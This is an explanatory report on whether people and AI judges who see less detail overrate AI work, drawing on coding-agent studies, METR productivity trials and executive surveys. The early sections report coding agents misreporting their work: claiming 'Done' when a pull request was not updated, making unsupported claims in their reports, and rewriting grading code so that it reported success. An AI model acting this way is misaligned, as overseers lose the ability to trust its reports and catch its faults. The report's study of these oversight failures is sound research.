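# Do overseers who are further from the details overrate AI work?

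## What does it mean to judge AI work from a distance?

An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools, with little human input. Agents write software, deal with customers and draft legal documents, and a single task can take thousands of actions. The overseer is the person or program that judges the work and can accept it, reject it or act on it. Hardly anyone reads every action, so the overseer usually judges from something shorter, such as a plan, a test result, a summary, a finished document or a row of totals. Often the overseer is an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's output.

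Overseers who don't see the details of AI work may overrate it, because faults tend to be in the details. But an overseer who knows how little they are seeing might instead mark the work down, or just make larger errors in both directions. We need evidence to tell which happens, and that evidence is hard to interpret without clear definitions of "distance" and "overrating".

### One change at five levels of view

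*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines real conversations between developers and coding agents. In one, a developer asked an agent to clear the conflicts from a pull request, which is a proposed change waiting for a project's approval. The agent merged the code, passed 225 tests, pushed the result and reported "Done." But it had pushed to a new branch in the main repository, while the pull request drew on a branch in the contributor's own copy of the project, so the pull request was not updated.

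How bad this looks depends on the level of view, that is, on how much of the work reaches the overseer. With the full record of steps, the overseer has the push command and its destination on the screen. With the changed lines alone, they have a merge that was in fact fine. The test results are 225 passes. The agent's own summary is "Done." In a manager's monthly figures the change would be one more completed task. So this fault drops out at the very first step away from the record, and nothing further along brings it back. (What caught it was none of the five. The user looked at the pull request, which still showed conflicts.)

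An overseer who sees only the changed lines, rather than the full record, cannot see how the agent produced them. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) collect cases of agents that copied a fix from a project's later history or rewrote the grading code so that it reported success. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) also reports shortcuts and guesses behind correct answers, which its team found by searching the logs. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where agents build other agents, one builder vouched for a final file that differed from every version it had run, which an overseer could not have learned from the file alone.

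An overseer who sees the test results instead of the changed lines misses everything the tests do not exercise. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a patch to the web framework Django that passes every existing test because the tests check only the output of one escaping function, while the code that processes web addresses further downstream remains unfixed. Test results also don't show the quality of the code. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation group METR had four maintainers of open-source projects review 296 AI-written pull requests from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that grades fixes to real software issues by running tests. The maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the pull requests that passed the tests. They rejected some for style and house standards, and others because the code didn't fix the problem or broke something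 else.

Tests can also fail correct work. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) looked for benchmark tasks whose tests demand more than the task description does, loosened those tests, and regraded patches that had failed them. Between 64% and 72% of them passed. Some of these may still have been incorrect, because 32% of failed patches also passed when the same procedure forced a loosening on tasks that had raised no suspicion. METR found a valid patch wrongly failed on only one of the 27 issues it checked, but that sample is small, and *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* specifically searched for tasks with overly strict tests.

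An overseer who reads the agent's summary instead of test results replaces an independent check with the agent's own account. Yang and colleagues compared 435 such reports with the records behind them and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37%. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, found clear mismatches in only 1.7% of 23,247 agent pull requests, and *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) also found that descriptions generally fit the code. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because the methods differed. Gong and colleagues used an automatic score that compares a description with the changed lines, and in validation it caught only about 55% of the mismatches that human annotators had marked. Yang and colleagues had people check each claim against the whole record. If an agent reported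 "Done" after a good merge in the wrong repository, the automatic comparison would probably miss the error and the manual check would probably catch it.

An overseer who sees monthly figures instead of summaries can no longer see individual changes. Ten bad approvals and ten bad refusals cancel out in the total. But totals can reveal a trend, such as a rising number of reversed changes, that someone reviewing a single change would miss.

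### Level of view, expertise and position

People who talk about "distance" tend to conflate level of view with expertise and position. Expertise is the overseer's ability to recognise a fault when it is in view. Position is whether the overseer did the work, manages it, paid for it or bears its consequences.

Another case from Yang and colleagues shows that having a detailed view of the work is different from having the expertise to judge it. A developer had errors about missing database tables. The agent added code to create the tables and announced that they would now exist in time. The tables were still not created, because the routine threw away every block of database commands that began with a comment, and every block did. A senior database engineer might read only the announcement, while a trainee in their first week reads every line of the code. Both might approve the work, the engineer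 because the announcement doesn't reveal the fault and the trainee because they don't recognize it in the code. More detail would let the engineer spot the fault at once but would do little for the trainee. An overseer's position can vary independently of both view and expertise. The engineer, for example, might be checking a colleague's work or defending a tool that they persuaded the company to buy.

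Experiments with AI judges can separate the effect of how much a judge sees from the effect of how capable it is. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulated a customer-support desk and produced 400 runs, 100 of them clean and 300 with one planted fault each, such as a refund issued without the eligibility check. A mid-sized language model that saw only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 61% of the faulty runs and 33% of the clean ones. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged 86% of the faulty runs and none of the clean ones. A smaller model with the same full view flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so it could barely tell faulty runs from clean ones.

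What the overseer is told to look for matters too. Mohammadi also showed the mid-sized model every step but asked it only about the reply. Among faults that left the reply unchanged, it flagged faulty runs 69 percentage points more often than their clean originals. The gap was 100 points when it was told to check each step. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) reports AI judges that did no better with more information. One judge scored 0.640 at telling real successes from false ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.632 when given the full task specification, which was more than the agent itself had.

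Scalable oversight addresses this difficulty. The term covers methods meant to let overseers supervise AI work they could not fully check alone, for instance by having a second AI system point out faults or by breaking a large judgment into pieces small enough to check. These methods matter more as AI systems outgrow their overseers' expertise, because seeing the full record does not help an overseer who cannot follow it.

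### Overrating, and two ways of being wrong

Overseers overrate AI work if, on average over many pieces of work, they judge it more favourably than an independent reference measure does, such as logged time, a computer-checked proof or a detailed expert review. When the judgment is a yes or no, they can err by approving flawed work (false acceptance) or rejecting sound work (false rejection).

In an invented example, an agent makes 100 changes, of which 70 are sound and 30 are flawed by the reference measure. Two overseers judge all 100, one after reading the work closely and the other from summaries.

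| | Close reader | Summary reader |
|---|---|---|
| Sound changes accepted (of 70) | 65 | 68 |
| Flawed changes accepted (of 30) | 6 | 24 |
| All changes accepted | 71 | 92 |
| Overrating (accepted minus 70) | 1 point | 22 points |
| False acceptance rate | 20% | 80% |
| False rejections | 5 | 2 |

Overrating here is false acceptances minus false rejections, which is 6 − 5 = 1 for the close reader and 24 − 2 = 22 for the summary reader. The close reader's almost perfect total is partly luck, because the five sound changes rejected nearly cancelled out the six flawed ones accepted. A manager who saw only the total of 71 would think the reviewing was close to faultless.

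Bias, the tendency to be too favourable on average, is therefore different from poor discrimination, the inability to tell good work from bad. An overseer who accepted 70 of the changes at random would accept about 49 sound ones and 21 flawed ones, and would show no bias. A simple measure of discrimination is the share of sound work accepted minus the share of flawed work accepted. This is 73 percentage points for the close reader, 17 for the summary reader and zero for the overseer who accepts at random.

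The same overseer can overrate one set of AI work and underrate another, depending on how much of it is faulty. Mohammadi's reply-only judge passed 116 of the 300 faulty runs and rejected 33 of the 100 clean ones, so it overrated the set by 83 runs in 400, or about 21 percentage points. If only 5% of the runs had been faulty, which is closer to what one would hope for in a working product, a judge with the same error rates would have underrated the work by about 29 points, because it would have had many more clean runs to reject. A finding that distant overseers overrate work by some number of points therefore applies to the mix of faulty and clean work in that study, and can reverse with a different mix.

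Some of what looks like overrating is probably error in the reference measure. METR resubmitted human-written changes that the projects had accepted years ago, and the maintainers approved only 68% of them, so METR adjusts its figures for this noise. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, found a similar problem with tests. Li gave three AI judges a software issue and the patch (the changed lines), and compared their verdicts with the test results for 35 agents. The typical false acceptance rate was 40% for one judge and about 66% for the other two, with false rejection between 10% and 22%. A separate model, which could see the maintainers' own fix, then reviewed a sample of the disagreements. It disputed the tests on 23% of the failed patches that most judges had accepted, and on 49% of the passed patches that most had rejected. That model may make the same mistakes as the judges,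 so its verdicts don't replace the tests.

### What would count for and against the claim

A clean test would have overseers with the same expertise and position rate the same work on the same scale, and would vary only how much detail they see. If overseers who see less rate the work further above the reference measure, that supports the claim that distance leads to overrating. If the average ratings match and only the spread grows, distance makes ratings less reliable but not higher. If ratings fall as overseers see less detail, the claim is wrong for that kind of work.

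Few comparisons meet all of these conditions. Comparing a manager's opinion with an engineer's changes view, expertise and position all at once. Passing a test suite and earning a maintainer's approval are slightly different scales. A finished project is also not quite the same work as the plan for it, which complicates the study that scored research ideas in both forms.

Evidence that overseers are missing details is not enough to show that they overrate the work either. In *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a model answer 4,799 questions about 37 coding tasks. It got 52.0% right from the agents' reports, 73.6% from the full terminal output and 92.7% from the complete record. The reports left out a lot of information, but a reader who can't tell which test scripts an agent wrote won't necessarily rate the agent more highly. In *The Observability Gap*,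 Wang and Wang (2026) found that people who gave a coding agent feedback on its visible output alone could not reliably identify the cause of a bug. They could still see that something was wrong, so this finding doesn't show that they overrated the work.

Distance makes overseers overrate AI work only if the details they miss are mostly unfavorable. Agents' summaries show signs of omitting unfavorable details. In *AgentSWE*, the record contradicted nine final reports, and in all nine the agent had claimed completion. It contradicted none of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted partial completion or failure. These numbers are small, and an agent that admits failure has little left to overstate.

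Some results suggest that judging from a distance can also underrate AI work. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists reasons why AI judges mark successful phone tasks as failures: the judge relies on the last screenshot and misses proof from earlier steps, or the agent changed a setting that never shows on the screen. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of an airline-booking benchmark and concluded that errors and ambiguities in the tasks had led outcome scores to understate the agents' reliability by nearly 50%.

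The most direct evidence against the claim comes from a randomised experiment by Li. Three AI judges assessed patches from 21 agents on 100 issues, with or without the agent's closing message. If confident accounts persuade overseers, the message should have increased false acceptance. False acceptance changed by −1.5, −0.5 and +0.6 percentage points, none distinguishable from zero. However, the judges saw the changed lines in both conditions, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when they see only the message.

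People can also overrate AI work when they are close to it. In a METR trial, open-source developers believed that AI had sped them up, but the trial measured a slowdown. So when a distant overseer overrates work, that is evidence that distance matters only if a close overseer overrates the same work less.

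## How far apart are perceived and measured developer speedups?

The METR trial in which developers misjudged their own speed ran from February to June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, had 16 programmers complete 246 tasks in their own open-source projects. The programmers knew their code well, having worked on the project for an average of five years and made an average of 1,500 commits (saved changes) to it. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards for new contributions.

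Each developer listed real tasks, such as bug fixes and new features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided which tasks allowed AI. Defining the tasks first avoids a problem with studies that count finished changes, in which a developer who splits one change into three looks three times as productive. On AI-allowed tasks, developers could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

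For each task, the developers reported their active working time before submitting the change for review, and then any time they spent on what the reviewer asked for. They usually recorded their screens as well, so Becker and colleagues could check the self-reports. On the tasks with usable recordings, the recording lengths implied a slowdown of 25% and the self-reported times implied 24%.

### What the developers believed and what the times were

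Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards, they believed it had cut their time by 20%. The tasks on which they were allowed to use AI actually took 19% longer, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

The 19% slowdown comes from the regression log(time) = α + β × AI + δ × log(forecast), where AI is 1 if the task allowed AI and 0 if not, and the forecast is the developer's own estimate of how long the task would take without AI. The percentage change in time is e^β − 1. The regression includes the forecast because random assignment happened to put slightly harder tasks in the AI group. Without that adjustment, the slowdown is 34%.

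Becker and colleagues also collected forecasts from 34 economists and 54 machine-learning experts while the trial was still running. For a task that takes 100 minutes without AI, the various beliefs and the measured result look like this:

| | Minutes with AI | Too optimistic by |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 61 | 58 |
| Machine-learning experts' forecast | 62 | 57 |
| Developers' forecast | 76 | 43 |
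| Developers' estimate afterwards | 80 | 39 |
| Measured | 119 | |

With 16 developers, the slowdown is not very certain. The interval starts at 2%, and a method that accounts for which developers happened to take part gives a somewhat wider one. The overestimate is more certain. Even if tasks really took only 2% longer, a belief that they took 20% less time would be 22 points too favourable.

Inexperience with the tools might explain part of the slowdown, but the evidence is weak. One developer had used Cursor for more than 50 hours and seemed to be about 25% faster with AI. After publication, a second developer, who was slower with AI, reported over 100 hours of practice, more than the data showed. Pooling the two gives an estimated speedup of roughly zero.

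The developers could tell long tasks from short ones reasonably well. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for AI-allowed tasks and 0.59 for the rest. They also had some idea of where AI would help. There was no slowdown on tasks where they forecast a saving of a third or more, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank. But their forecasts had a large bias across all tasks.

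### Were the outsiders wrong because they were further away?

The economists and machine-learning experts were about 15 points more optimistic than the developers, as one would expect if distance inflates judgments. They could earn up to $50 each for accurate forecasts (up to $100 for about a third of them), and they had a detailed description of the projects and the study design.

But the two groups did different things. The developers gave two times for each of their own tasks, from which Becker and colleagues calculated an overall saving, while the experts gave a single ratio for the whole trial. Neither group was judging finished work. The experts may also have relied on published research. Becker and colleagues list six earlier studies of AI and software productivity, with gains between 21% and 65%, and a forecast of 38% or 39% falls well within that range. Most of those studies used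 simpler tasks, or counted output instead of timing a fixed piece of work, so someone who had read all six carefully could have made the same mistake.

The developers' own error is harder to explain by distance from the details, because they had done the work themselves. Three-quarters of them said that they read every line of AI-generated code they used. They had also recorded most of the times that contradicted them.

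The developers misjudged AI's overall effect on their speed. The exit survey asked for one number: 2 if AI had made them twice as fast, 0.5 if it had made them twice as slow, 1 if it had made no difference. Becker and colleagues held the exit interviews between a day and about six weeks after a developer's last task. To answer well, developers had to compare how long their tasks took with AI to how long the same tasks would have taken without it, and no developer had done any task both ways. Randomising 246 tasks makes it possible to estimate the average difference, which developers could not do just from having worked on their own share of the tasks.

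So the trial is evidence of a gap between developers' overall impressions and their logged time. It isn't evidence that rank or ignorance causes the gap, because the developers with the wrong impression were neither managers nor unfamiliar with the work. They may still have been far from the details when they answered, since they were summarizing several dozen hours of work from memory. Testing that would take another group of developers who answered with their time records in front of them, and the trial had no such group. It also had no managers, but it does provide a baseline for judging them. If people who did the work can be 39 points too favourable about the time it took, the same error in a manager's estimate isn't necessarily caused by distance from the work.

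The error was also about time, not quality. The developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor, and more than half said they often had to make major changes to AI-written code. Like the maintainers who turned down about half of the test-passing pull requests, they could be strict about a particular piece of code, but they still came away with an optimistic view of the whole.

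### The February 2026 update

The tools in that trial are now several generations old, so its 19% figure should not be taken as AI's effect on developers today. METR started a new study in August 2025 with newer tools and more developers. METR (2026) published early results in February, with data from 57 developers, 143 repositories and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had been in the original trial.

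For those ten, the change in time with AI was −18%, with an interval from −38% to +9%. For the 47 new developers, it was −4%, with an interval from −15% to +9%. Negative numbers mean less time, so the best guess is that both groups were faster with AI, although both intervals include no change. METR writes of "a speedup of -18%", which read literally would be a slowdown. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes the estimate for the original group as "essentially unchanged", apparently because it treats the −18% as another slowdown. But the estimate went from 19% more time, for all 16 developers, to 18% less time, for the ten who came back.

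METR thinks the real speedup is probably larger than these figures because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, between 30% and 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting work that would take 20 hours by hand but that AI could finish in two. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably also discouraged some developers.

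Suppose that AI halves the time on three of a developer's ten tasks and makes no difference to the other seven. If the developer keeps those three out of the study, the measured effect is zero. This kind of selection is why METR calls its estimate a likely lower bound. Selection can also happen after randomisation. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the longest ones, the remaining no-AI tasks were too easy for a fair comparison, which would also understate the speedup from AI.

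This argument only needs developers to rank tasks correctly, which they did fairly well in 2025, even though the earlier trial had shown their expectations to be wrong. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a blogger's reanalysis of the newer data, is consistent with this. It estimates a 6% speedup over the whole sample, 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, and 25% for the developer with the largest estimated gain. These differences are modest, but the data include only tasks that developers were willing to submit, which leaves out the 20-hour job.

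Developers' refusal to work without AI is weaker evidence of a speedup than it seems. After the 2025 trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, although the group had been slower with AI than without it. They may have liked it for reasons other than speed.

Some problems with the newer data could have made the measured speedup either too high or too low. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did unrelated work while an agent was busy, found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. Some said the quality of their finished work, such as how much documentation or how many tests they wrote, differed depending on whether AI was allowed, so the comparison was not always between equivalent work. METR calls the data "only very weak evidence" for how much the speedup has grown. The update also gives no average for the speedup these developers believed they got, so the 39-point gap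 may have closed as the tools improved, or the beliefs may have risen along with the speed.

### Three times as fast, but not three times as valuable

In a separate survey between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, mostly engineers, researchers and academics, how AI had affected their work. Their median estimate of the speedup was 3x. Three differently worded questions about the value of the work gave medians between 1.4x and 2x.

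Two different speedup estimates can both be right if they cover different tasks. In a May note, METR (2026) distinguishes the speedup on old tasks, which a person would do without AI, from the speedup on new tasks, which they choose once they have it. METR expects the gain in value to lie between the two.

The survey gives an interactive dashboard as an example of a task that takes little time with AI. In an illustration with invented numbers, a researcher has ten hours. Before AI, she spends all ten on analysis, which AI does not speed up. A dashboard would be worth as much to her as two hours of analysis, but it would take 20 hours to build by hand, so she never builds it. With AI, it takes one hour, so she builds it and spends the other nine hours on analysis.

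Her old tasks go no faster, so their speedup is 1x. Her new set of tasks would have taken 9 + 20 = 29 hours without AI and now takes ten, a speedup of 2.9x. The new set is worth 9 + 2 = 11 hours of analysis instead of ten, or 1.1 times as much. If someone asks how much faster AI has made her, she can honestly answer 2.9x. A manager who takes that to mean 2.9 times as much research will badly overrate the work, even though nobody has misjudged how long anything took.

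Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, call tasks like the dashboard "Cadillac tasks". They model a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among tasks to get the most value. The ordering of the three measures follows from her choices. With AI, she could have kept her old mix of tasks and done more of it. She chose something at least as good, so the gain in value is at least as large as the speedup on old tasks. Before AI, she could have done a scaled-down version of her new mix but chose not to, so the gain in value is no larger than the speedup on new tasks. This simple version of the argument assumes that doubling the amount of every task doubles the value, and that the worker chooses well. If she builds dashboards because building them is fun, the gain in value can fall below both limits.

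The survey answers fit this ordering, but they are only beliefs, and METR had no measurements to check most of them against. Respondents thought that AI had raised the value of their work 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and they expected 2.5x by March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to what the trial's developers believed at the time, since a 20% cut in time amounts to a speed of 1.25x. The match is only suggestive, because the survey asked different people and asked about value, not speed. The trial developers' recorded times, however, showed a slowdown. The survey sample may also be unrepresentative, because only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and people who find AI exciting may be more likely to fill in a long questionnaire about it.

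METR's own staff gave lower value figures than any other group in the survey. METR leans weakly towards the explanation that its staff know about the 2025 trial and have corrected their estimates. It also says they may have overcorrected, or their work may be different. The survey can't show which explanation is right.

METR did look closely at the seven people with the largest claims, each of whom had answered 10x or more to at least two of the value questions. For two of them it could inspect public output, and it concluded that both had overstated the gain. Two others described feats that METR found hard to square with its sense of what agents could do. One really did seem to have agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, which METR thought was better described as speed or quantity than as value. The remaining two had given too little detail to judge. This is a useful check,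 but it is a check on outliers. The wildest answers to any survey are the ones most likely to be wrong, so it is weak evidence about a respondent who said 2x. (For future surveys METR suggests asking managers or productivity researchers, who it thinks might give less biased answers.)

Detailed records of work done with AI don't remove the problem if the time the work would have taken without AI is still a guess. METR (2026) took 5,305 transcripts of seven technical staff working with the coding agent Claude Code in January 2026, and had an AI judge estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from about 1.5x to 13x. The researcher who ran the exercise believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower and treats the result as a soft upper bound. The staff had chosen these tasks because they had an agent available.

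Counts of output need the same care, because an eightfold rise in code implies a much smaller rise in research. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, starts from Anthropic's statement that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If coding used to take half of a researcher's time and nothing else has become faster, the gain in research output under a standard economic model is 8 to the power of 0.5, or about 2.8x. But in METR's 2025 trial, developers added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines of code when they could use AI. Dividing by 1.83, which Kwa takes as the middle of that range, reduces the eightfold increase to 4.4-fold. When he also assumes that AI helps more with low-stakes code than with important code, the gain in research output drops to between 1.84x and 2.08x. Kwa thinks such a large correction is unlikely and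 estimates roughly 2.5x, though some colleagues disagree with the analysis.

Gains also shrink between writing code and getting it to customers. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) cites work by Demirer and others in which the gains associated with AI coding tools are smaller for projects and releases than for commits. Developers released more new applications without a matching rise in total application use. Some of the burden may fall on other people. *Vibe Coding* cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers, in which individual gains persisted while review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster than the gains.

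Measured time can mislead too. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) models a worker who checks AI output for defects. A worker who trusts the AI too much checks less and looks faster, but loses κ(m − 1 − ln m) minutes to defects that slip through, where m is the factor by which they over-trust it and κ is the average time it takes to find a defect that is there. If κ is ten minutes and m is 3, the loss is about nine minutes. The 2025 METR trial limits this problem in a way that few workplaces that measure speed do, because the projects reviewed changes strictly and the recorded time included the work after review.

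### Do other trials find the same gap?

In at least one trial, developers appear to have underestimated how much AI helped them. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) contrasts the METR result with an earlier experiment on GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant. Freelance developers who had the tool finished a standard programming task 56% faster than those who did not, but on average they estimated their gain at only about 35%. The underestimate may be noise, because the confidence interval for the measured effect runs from 21% to 89%, which includes 35%.

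The two trials differ in almost everything. The Copilot participants built a basic web server from scratch, a kind of program that appears often in AI models' training data, while METR's developers worked in large old codebases they knew very well. The measured effects were far apart, 56% faster in the Copilot trial and 19% slower in METR's, but participants' estimates were closer, at 35% and 20% faster. Perhaps people guess at a moderate speedup whatever happens, in which case they would overrate AI where it does little and underrate it where it does a lot. Two trials can't establish that, but if it's true, the 39-point gap in METR's trial would reflect hard tasks and early-2025 tools, and subtracting it from everyone's self-report would be a mistake.

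Larger studies tend to measure either perceived or actual speedup, not both. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) summarises a randomised trial of 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company. The average gain was 26%, most of it among junior developers, with little or none for senior developers who knew their codebase. The trial had over 300 times as many participants as METR's 2025 trial, but it measured completed work rather than the time taken over a fixed list of tasks. *Evolving with AI* (2026) includes both a survey and logs. In the survey, 82.3% of respondents said that AI tools had raised their productivity. In the logs, the number of characters that AI users typed grew by 587 a month, against 75 for non-users. More typing could mean higher productivity or just greater verbosity, so we can't tell from the logs whether the 82.3% were right.

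Counting results in the wider literature does not settle the question either. In the systematic review *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), almost all the results on time are favourable, and the results as a whole look more favourable where the reporting format leaves less room for interpretation. Yet five of the eight results that assess the AI tools themselves are negative. Developers can apparently think a tool is unreliable and still feel that it helps them, much as METR's developers rejected most of the AI's suggestions but believed it had sped them up by 20%.

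METR knows of only one study, its own 2025 trial, that gathered survey answers and field-experiment results from the same people on the same measure. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) provides newer evidence from outside software, on much smaller tasks. It reports three preregistered studies with 2,691 participants, using tasks such as mental arithmetic, summarising a text or naming Olympic medallists. One group predicted how long the tasks would take with and without a chatbot, and another group did them. The predicted saving was 55.7 seconds and the actual saving was 7.5. People predicted unaided times quite well, at 99 seconds against an actual 93.7, but they expected the tasks to take 43.3 seconds with AI when they actually took 86.2. On the easier versions of the tasks, AI made people about ten seconds slower, partly because writing or even pasting a prompt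 takes time.

The people predicting had never done the tasks, but another of the studies counts against distance as the explanation. In that study, first-hand experience made the misjudgment worse. Yu and colleagues randomly assigned participants to do two tasks with or without AI, then let them choose whether to use it for two more easy tasks. Those who had just used AI chose it 44.5% of the time, against 27.7% for the others, and were more inclined to believe it was faster.

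Developers may overestimate their speedup because AI makes work feel easier. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a near-identical study with 1,237 participants. There was no overall difference in time between people working with AI and people working alone, but those with AI rated their effort 0.61 points lower on a seven-point scale. People may assume that work that takes less effort also takes less time. Some of METR's developers also said that AI made work feel easier. One said it "felt like less effort", though another noticed no difference. Yu and colleagues did not ask participants afterwards how long a task had taken, so it is still a guess that people think they worked faster because the work felt easier.

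## Do managers and executives see more benefit than the people doing the work?

In two large surveys from 2026, the more senior people were, the more time they said AI saved them. For BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), the consultancy surveyed 11,749 office workers and asked how much time AI saved them. Among regular users, 42% of frontline employees, 52% of managers and 60% of leaders said at least eight hours a week, or about a working day. Regular users are people who use AI daily or several times a week, and fewer frontline employees qualify. If everyone else saves less than a day, which seems a safe assumption, the gap across the whole workforce is wider:

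| | Regular AI users | Regular users who save 8+ hours | Everyone at that rank who saves 8+ hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontline employees | 74% | 42% | about 31% |
| Managers | 88% | 52% | about 46% |
| Leaders | 93% | 60% | about 56% |

Section, a company that sells AI training and software, found a wider gap when it surveyed 5,000 office workers for *The AI Proficiency Report* (2026). They worked at companies with at least 1,000 staff in the US, the UK and Canada. The CHRO Association, a body for heads of human resources, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that more than 40% of top executives said AI saved them over eight hours a week, while 40% of employees said it saved them no time. Futurism's *Head in the Cloud* identifies those employees as non-managers.

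BCG and Section both sell help with adopting AI, so they have a commercial interest in finding a gap between leaders and staff. (In the June edition, Section's chief executive calls top executives "still delusional".) Their numbers could still be right, but they are all self-reported, and the two surveys disagree about how much time people save overall. In Section's whole sample, 14% said they saved eight hours or more. BCG's figure is 52% of regular users, or about 44% of all respondents on the assumption above. That 30-point difference between the surveys is larger than the 25-point gap between leaders and frontline employees in BCG's survey.

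Another survey casts doubt on the leaders' reported time savings. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia, and found that they used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Only 7% used it for more than five hours. To save eight hours in 1.5 hours of use, an executive would have to do 9.5 hours of work in that time. That is more than six times the normal speed, compared with a median speedup of 3x in METR's survey of technical workers. BCG's leaders may be much heavier users, since 28% of the executives in *Firm Data on AI* didn't use AI at work at all, but it is still hard to believe that most of BCG's leaders save a full day.

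### What economists asked executives

Economists have mostly asked executives about their companies rather than their own working week. Yotzov and colleagues asked how AI had affected sales per employee over the past three years. Executives chose one of five answers, and the researchers counted a large rise or fall as 7.5%, a small one as 2.5%, and no impact as zero. Most executives (89%) chose no impact, and the average was a gain of 0.29%. Over the next three years, they expected an average gain of 1.4%, although 60% still expected no impact.

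These samples are probably better than the consultancies'. In the US and UK panels, the organisers recruited executives by phone, confirmed their positions and did not pay them. The executives had also been answering questions about their firms' sales and employment for years.

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, surveyed nearly 750 executives, most of them chief financial officers, through Duke University and two Federal Reserve Banks. To estimate AI's effect on productivity, they asked directly how much AI had changed output per worker. They made a second estimate by asking how much AI had changed revenue and employment, then subtracting the change in employment from the change in revenue.

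Suppose a finance chief says that AI raised output per worker by "1 to 5%" and made little or no difference to revenue or headcount. The researchers code the direct answer as the midpoint, 3%, and the implied gain as zero. These are the averages across all firms:

| | Reported gain in output per worker | Gain implied by revenue and employment |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 2026 (expected) | 3.0% | 1.8% |

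The abstract describes this as perceived gains exceeding "measured" gains, but the measured figure comes from the same executives rather than from company accounts. The same questionnaire asked them how much of the change in revenue and headcount was due to AI. So the gap is an apparent inconsistency within each executive's own answers. They may overrate AI's effect on output or underrate its effect on revenue. Both answers could also be right, because a worker can produce more without the company selling more.

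Baslandze and colleagues favour a version of the last explanation, in which revenue arrives late. Staff may finish tasks faster but spend much of the time they save on learning and experimenting, and customers take a while to pay for a better product. As evidence, they cite the gains executives reported for 2025, which are close to the implied gains for 2026 in all four sectors they studied.

That match is weaker support than it seems, because the 2026 figures are forecasts by the same people. It shows only that executives expect the revenue to come. The gap also stays at 1.2 percentage points in both years. A one-year delay would produce that pattern if the gains keep growing, but so would executives consistently overstating the gains when asked about them directly. Baslandze and colleagues list respondents' optimism among the limits of survey data.

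The answers in the two economic studies are also very different. Executives reported a gain of 1.8% in one year when asked about output per worker, and 0.29% over three years when asked about sales per employee. The comparison is rough because the surveys covered different firms and countries, but it suggests that executives report smaller gains when a question is about money. An executive could truthfully say that AI saves them a day a week and has had no impact on their company's sales per employee.

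### When employees answer the same questions

Yotzov and colleagues also put their company questions to about 3,000 US employees. The employees were more positive than the executives about AI's effect on productivity over the past three years, the reverse of the pattern in BCG's and Section's data. They were less positive about the next three years, expecting a gain of 0.9% while US executives expected 2.3%.

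Whether executives are more optimistic than employees depends on the question. Executives report saving more time themselves and expect more benefit to the company in the future, but they report less benefit to the company so far. Employees may not know their employer's sales per worker, so their answers about the past may be closer to a general impression of AI. Only the executives' forecast could turn out to be overrating in the sense used here, and it can't be checked against results until about the end of 2028.

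Section's June survey comes closer to comparing different ranks' answers to the same question. In it, 57% of top executives said their company had widely integrated AI into its workflows, compared with 18% of individual contributors (people who don't manage a team). Only 16% of workers said they used the agentic tools they had access to, which suggests that the executives were too optimistic. But executives may count a company-wide licence as integration, while employees judge by their own work. The question is also about how widely a company uses AI, so the answers don't show whether anyone overrates the work AI produces.

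### Why ranks could differ even if nobody overrated anything

In the BCG and Section surveys, people reported the hours AI saved in their own work, and executives do different work. If AI is better at summarising reports and drafting messages than at running a warehouse, leaders will save more time and should report more. Among frontline employees in BCG's survey, the savings vary greatly with the type of work. In marketing, 60% of regular users save at least eight hours, the same as among leaders. The figure is 53% in IT and 49% in finance, and since the frontline average is 42%, it must be much lower in some other functions.

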